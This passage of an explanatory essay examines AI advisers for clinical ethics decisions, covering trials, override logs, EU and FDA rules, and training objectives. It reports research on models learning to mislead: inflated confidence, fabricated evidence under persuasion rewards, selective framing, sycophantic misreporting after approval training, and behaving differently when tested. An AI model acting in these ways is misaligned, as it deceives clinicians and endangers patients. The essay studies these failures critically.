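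Checking for unfairness takes a much larger trial. To detect a 10-point difference in how much unsound advice harms two equally large patient groups, researchers need roughly four times as many independent decisions, or about 1,160 in each trial group. They should also draw each clinician's cases from a large pool, since results from the same six dilemmas might not apply to others.

### Measuring what the AI adds to real decisions

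Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than with hypothetical ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for evaluating real decisions. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which the human sees the AI's recommendation, and the human makes the decision in every case.

One obstacle is that some decisions, such as withdrawing life support, prevent researchers from seeing whether they were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and prove that researchers can still work out the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the AI. These invented figures show how.

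| Per 1,000 patients | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors withdrew treatment | 400 | 450 |
| Doctors continued treatment and the patient died | 200 | 190 |
| Doctors continued treatment and the patient recovered | 400 | 360 |

Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so about the same number in each would have recovered with continued treatment. Since 40 fewer recovered when doctors saw the advice, those doctors must have withdrawn treatment from about 40 more patients who would have recovered. They also continued treatment for 10 fewer patients who died anyway. The advice therefore added a net 30 errors, although each group's total is unknown. If a hospital counts wrongly withdrawing treatment as three times as bad as continuing it in vain, the net harm is 3 × 40 − 10 = 110.

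The method assumes that the advice affects patients only through the decision. That would be false if nurses who saw a gloomy prediction gave less attentive care. The errors here are also factual, and some patients who would have recovered might not have wanted the treatment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation in about half of them. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the system from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not significantly change the error rate. The system alone would have performed worse than the judge, partly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released. Measuring only agreement would have shown that the system influenced the judge, but not whether it improved the judge's decisions.

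If a hospital trial shows doctors the AI's advice for only some patients, they may apply what they learn from it to the others. That would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients would reduce the problem but require more patients.

### What override logs can show

Once a hospital adopts an AI, it can log each recommendation and what the clinician did. A low override rate is hard to interpret, because an ordinary log doesn't record what the clinician would have decided alone.

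Changes in the override log are more informative. Suppose the override rate falls from 12% to 4% in six months while the AI and the mix of patients stay the same. Clinicians may be checking less, or they may have learned that the AI is usually right, and the hospital should find out which. It should also look for the cause if the rate jumps after a software update, or if clinicians override advice to withdraw treatment much less often for disabled patients than for others.

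In a random 5% of cases, the software could prompt clinicians to enter their own decision before it shows the AI's recommendation, which would make the log more informative. An ethics committee could also review a random sample of all recommendations. If it reviewed only the overrides, it would miss every case in which the clinician and the AI made the same mistake. Neither method would reliably catch a problem that nobody entered in the record, so the hospital should ask patients and families too.

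Checking real cases is also important because test results may not carry over. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A model that does so could give better advice in a trial than on a ward.

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in *Article 14*, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, providers must help the people who oversee such a system remember that they may rely on its output without thinking, or too much. Providers must also enable these people to disregard or override the output.

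Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered the scores even of doctors trained to evaluate AI critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, if a hospital gives a triage nurse three minutes per patient, a warning from the software's developer won't give her time to check the advice.

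These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for AI devices.

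The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when it decides which decision aids count as medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency replaced that version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final, though it isn't legally binding.

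Software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria set by Congress. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. It also states that automation bias increases when action is urgent, which is plausible, but the medical evidence for it is limited.

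The criteria concern advice about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, so it isn't clear how they apply to a recommendation about which of two patients should get a bed.

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the review criterion by giving clinicians a plain description of the algorithm, its data and its test results, along with relevant facts about the patient. But clinicians who can review the basis for advice don't always do so, and explanations have often failed to help them catch errors. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. Developers could include unsound recommendations in those tests and count how many clinicians reject them.

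## What should a model that gives ethical advice be trained to do?

A trial can show which of two finished models leads to better decisions, but developers have to choose what to reward during training. They usually reward the model for right answers. They could instead reward it when the clinician who reads its answer makes the right decision, and the two rewards sometimes favor different outputs.

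### Answer loss and decision loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its outputs get worse. Suppose a right decision does no harm and a wrong one does some, judged by a stated standard. The two aims are then:

answer loss = average harm if someone simply carried out the model's answer

decision loss = average harm of what the clinician decides after reading the model's output

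Suppose a model advises clinicians on patients who refuse treatment, and a verdict is right if it matches what the patient really wants. When the chart contains a clear written refusal, the model is right 95% of the time and clinicians working alone are right 80% of the time. When the patient may be delirious, the model is right only 70% of the time because it has no information about how the patient behaves at the bedside, and clinicians working alone are also right 70% of the time. When clinicians disagree with the model, they adopt its verdict 60% of the time, whether or not it is right.

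*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often people end up right, assuming that their errors and the AI's are independent. It adds up the cases where both were right, where the person was right and rejected wrong advice, and where the person was wrong and accepted right advice:

- Written refusal: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.89
- Possible delirium: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.70

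The model could also list things to check instead of giving a verdict, such as whether the patient said the same before she fell ill. Suppose clinicians who read the list are right in 85% of the cases with a written refusal and 80% of the cases with possible delirium.

| Share of cases that go wrong | Written refusal | Possible delirium |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict, if carried out | 5% | 30% |
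| Clinician without advice | 20% | 30% |
| Clinician after the verdict | 11% | 30% |
| Clinician after the list | 15% | 20% |

Answer loss always favours a verdict, because a list contains no answer to score. If all errors are equally harmful, decision loss favours the verdict when there is a written refusal, but favours the list when the patient may be delirious.

These numbers are invented. Real ones would have to come from experiments with clinicians, so decision loss is much more expensive to train on. Neither loss is defined in contested cases, where the standard doesn't settle the question. If developers label one option as right anyway, the model will learn the labellers' preference.

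### Training for the final decision

An early attempt to train for the team's performance is Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, published at a conference in 2021. They assumed that a person accepts a recommendation if the model is confident enough and otherwise does the task herself. A right decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and doing the task herself costs λ points in effort. If she gets a share *a* of tasks right, she should accept whenever

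model's confidence ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. She ignores recommendations below that threshold, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't matter. Training can give up accuracy there to gain it where she will rely on the model.

On hospital records used to predict deaths, a simple model trained this way raised the team's expected score from 0.694 to 0.760, while its own accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. But the expected score gives extra credit for confidence in the right answer. When Bansal and colleagues counted only whether decisions were right or wrong, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The gain in expected score also disappeared when the penalty for a mistake was 5 points, and medical mistakes are often serious. No people took part, and the researchers warn that accepting whatever a confident model recommends can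 be dangerous in real use.

Later work drops the assumption that everyone responds to advice in the same way. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, estimate how likely a particular expert is to accept advice that contradicts her, given her confidence and the model's. The expert decides first, and the model then either advises her or stays silent. Their loss includes a cost for each disagreement, because resolving one takes time. For a yes-or-no decision where every error costs 1, the model should speak only if

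chance she accepts × (2 × chance the advice is right − 1) > cost of a disagreement

Suppose the advice has a 70% chance of being right, so that accepting it has an expected benefit of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a disagreement subtracts 0.1. A doctor who accepts half of such advice should hear it, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than 0.1, but a doctor who accepts a fifth of it should not, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is less.

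This approach makes sense for routine advice, and in simulations it added more value than advisers that ignored how people respond. The problem with using it for ethical advice is that the doctor who listens least gets the fewest warnings. If patient B's chart contains a signed refusal of intensive care, the doctor should see it even if she will probably ignore it. The loss also treats the model's silence as agreement with her, and she may well read it that way. Silence can be harmful, as Jabbour and colleagues found when their AI withheld doubtful predictions.

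*When not to help* (2025) describes how to plan, over time, when a model should withhold advice so that people keep paying attention to the advice it does give. The method assumes that the advice is always right, which nobody can guarantee for moral questions.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of decision loss so far. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The model gave a list of cues beginning "Look for", without a verdict.

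1. The researchers collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers who had read a text and a list of cues.
2. They trained a simulator on these judgments to predict how a person would judge a given text after reading given cues.
3. They then trained a language model to write cues that, according to the simulator, would lead people to the right judgment.

In a new experiment with 1,277 people, those who read these cues were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw only the text. Readers were right at most 55% of the time when the model was trained to judge the texts correctly itself or to write explanations people preferred, or when a language model replaced the volunteers. With the original cues, that language model had been right 76.4% of the time, compared with only 51.3% for real people. A developer probably can't learn how clinicians respond to ethical advice by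 asking another model.

The cues also often implied an answer. When an AI had written the text, 81.4% of the trained model's lists pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with less than 40% for the other models. Readers could check the cues against the text, so this may be good help. But Shu and colleagues had shown that a trained model can move people towards a conclusion without stating it.

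### How a model could learn to mislead

The main objection to decision loss is that it rewards whatever gets the doctor to the right decision, including exaggeration and concealment. Suppose the model estimates that a patient has a 50% chance of survival and the doctor estimates 60%. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.33, the median in the Vienna triage experiment, an honest report of 50% moves her only to about 57%. To bring her to 50%, the model would have to report about 30%.

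If another doctor then fully adopted the 30%, the patient would probably lose the bed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies the general problem of how to design a recommendation when the adviser can anticipate how people will combine it with other information.

There is experimental evidence that people can make better judgments when an AI overstates its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice, then used the model to adjust the confidence an AI displayed. The AI's answers stayed the same, but the displayed confidence was higher than its accuracy justified. People who saw the inflated confidence made more accurate final judgments on tasks such as dating a painting, with a gain of 5.2 percentage points among British participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree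 that this can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. They tested no clinicians and didn't study what happens once people learn how the AI behaves.

Models can also learn to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials, with another model as the juror. The only substantial reward was for moving the juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they gave nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

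Unlike this reward, decision loss favors persuasion only when the clinician ends up right. A model trained on it has no incentive to persuade her of a wrong decision, but it still has an incentive to support a right one with false claims. This incentive would probably be strongest with stubborn clinicians, since the models fabricated most when the juror was hard to persuade.

Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on acceptable persuasion, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct. Improving a model's ability to spot fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. Some fabrications weren't deliberate, because the models sometimes failed to detect that their claims had no support.

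### Is it enough to report only what is true?

One proposed limit would let training change when and how a model responds, but not what it reports as true. The model could give a verdict, a list or no answer, but it would have to report 50% if its estimate was 50%. A developer could enforce part of this limit by training one component to estimate the facts, scoring it only on accuracy, and then freezing it. Decision loss would train only a second component, which presents those estimates, and software could check that the numbers it presents match the first component's.

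The limit would rule out the false 30%, the inflated confidence and the invented evidence, but not misleading people with true statements. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. This made it less persuasive, but people's belief in the conspiracies still rose significantly. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context.

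Models also present facts selectively without being asked to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 decisions, some of them in healthcare. Each configuration wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The models tended to put favourable facts earlier and use language that suited the goal, such as "just $8,900" for a large cost, but they hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts. On a framing scale where each fact scores from −1 to 1, the average shift ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Giannouris and colleagues didn't measure the summaries' effect on readers, so it's unclear how many decisions such shifts would change.

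So the limit has to cover the overall impression as well as each statement. Developers could test this by showing some clinicians the trained model's presentation and others a plain list of the same facts, then asking both groups about the patient's odds and wishes. If the clinicians who saw the model's presentation answer less accurately, it has misled them, even if it improves their decisions.

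An exaggeration tuned to the average doctor misleads the one who trusts the model most, and doctors who discover it may start to discount honest warnings too. A critic could reply that good decisions for patients matter more than candour towards doctors, and that some patients will die if useful exaggeration is banned. This is a serious objection when the right answer is known. The case for exaggeration is weaker on moral questions, because the clinician might dispute the developer's idea of the right decision if she could see it.

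### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, released in January 2026, tells Claude, the company's AI model, not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. It also tells Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A model that gave a figure of 30% so that a doctor would settle on 50% would fail that test.

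According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, any other training Claude receives, which would include training on decision loss, should be consistent with the document. This is a statement of intent, and the constitution warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, includes the principle "Seek the truth together", which means that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The announcement also says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits OpenAI sets. A hospital that buys an ethics adviser built on an OpenAI model should therefore ask which defaults the supplier has changed.

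Neither company's principles settle whether a model should give a verdict or a list. An honest verdict can still lead a tired doctor to stop thinking, and a list can steer her by what it includes. The principles do count against training a model to maximise how often clinicians follow its advice.

### Whose values should the advice follow?

A developer could give every hospital a model with the same values, or let each user adjust the model's values. Researchers have developed several ways to adjust a model, mostly for triage. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which means favouring patients who have behaved well.

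The method needs no retraining. A prompt describes what a person high or low in an attribute, such as fairness, would do, and the model answers five times with the desired description and five times with its opposite. An option's score is the number of times the model chooses it under the desired description minus the number of times it chooses it under the opposite. Suppose the model chooses patient A three times and patient B twice when the prompt describes a fair person, but A four times and B once when it describes an unfair person. A's score is 3 − 4 = −1 and B's is 2 − 1 = 1, so the system picks B. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to choose A under either description.

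With this method, the best model matched the intended choice in 83% of cases when the target was a high level of an attribute and 86% when it was a low level, up from about 50% for both. Hu and colleagues designed the intended choices to be obvious and tested one attribute at a time, so these results don't show that the model could copy a real doctor who has to balance several values.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes another method from In the Moment, the US military programme on AI triage. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's own profile. A clinician can inspect the ratings and the profile, so the value judgment is at least visible.

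A model can also adjust well in one direction and poorly in the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, expanded the triage scenarios to 200 and found that GPT-4o matched high targets 88% of the time but low targets only 22%. Their method, which has the model list the relevant factors, weight them and add up a score for each option, raised these figures to 90.5% and 68%. A low target can be reasonable, as when a hospital sets one for moral desert because it wants triage to ignore whether patients caused their own injuries. The percentages are averages across all the attributes, so the hospital would need to test moral desert separately.

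Matching the clinician's values is the most commercially attractive option, because medical staff in the military programme usually preferred to delegate to an AI matched to human priorities. Kitware reports that the programme's second phase aims to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. That target measures willingness to delegate decisions rather than patient outcomes.

Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the first judgment. An adviser that shares all of a doctor's values can still correct her factual errors, or notice when rushing has made her inconsistent. But it won't challenge a prejudice they share, and she may trust it more because it so often agrees with her.

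Training on users' approval could make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained to satisfy shoppers. When the models didn't know whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, they implied that it did in 20.9% of answers before training and 84.5% after. Tests of the models' internal beliefs suggested that they mostly still tracked the truth but had stopped reporting it. A hospital that trained its AI adviser on doctors' ratings would be using a similar reward.

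It is less clear how much harm an agreeable adviser does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones, but also as more trustworthy and convincing. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, so people can apparently trust an adviser they find sycophantic and still decide much as they would have without advice.

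The values a model's advice should follow probably depend on whose decision it is. Advice about one patient's treatment should follow that patient's values. Patients' wishes can't settle who gets the last bed, and if the advice followed the doctor's values, the answer would depend on who was on shift. Following each hospital's published policy is fairer and avoids imposing one company's values on every hospital. Matching the clinician's values has little use except to show her what her own stated priorities imply.

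### What the developer and the hospital should each change

The developer controls what training rewards, so it has to make sure that training doesn't reward exaggeration. It should also test whether the model's presentation misleads clinicians, and tell hospitals what it rewarded in training and which values the model tends to favour. A hospital can't do this by rewriting a prompt, and it usually can't see the training data.

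The hospital controls the model's standing instructions, which can undo the developer's work. In the JANUS experiments, the institution's goal took up a sentence or two of these instructions. A line such as "help us free up intensive care beds" could slant every summary about a dying patient without including a false statement. If the hospital wants to ration beds, it should state the rule in a policy that clinicians and patients can read, and have the model apply it openly. The hospital should also decide which cases get a verdict and which get a list, since it knows its staff and how much time they have.

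Decision loss requires data on what clinicians did after reading the advice, which only hospitals can supply. Hospitals should send decisions that someone has judged against a stated standard. Acceptance rates are easier to report, but training on them would reward persuasion. The judges shouldn't all be the clinicians who made the decisions, or the model will learn to treat their shared prejudices as correct.
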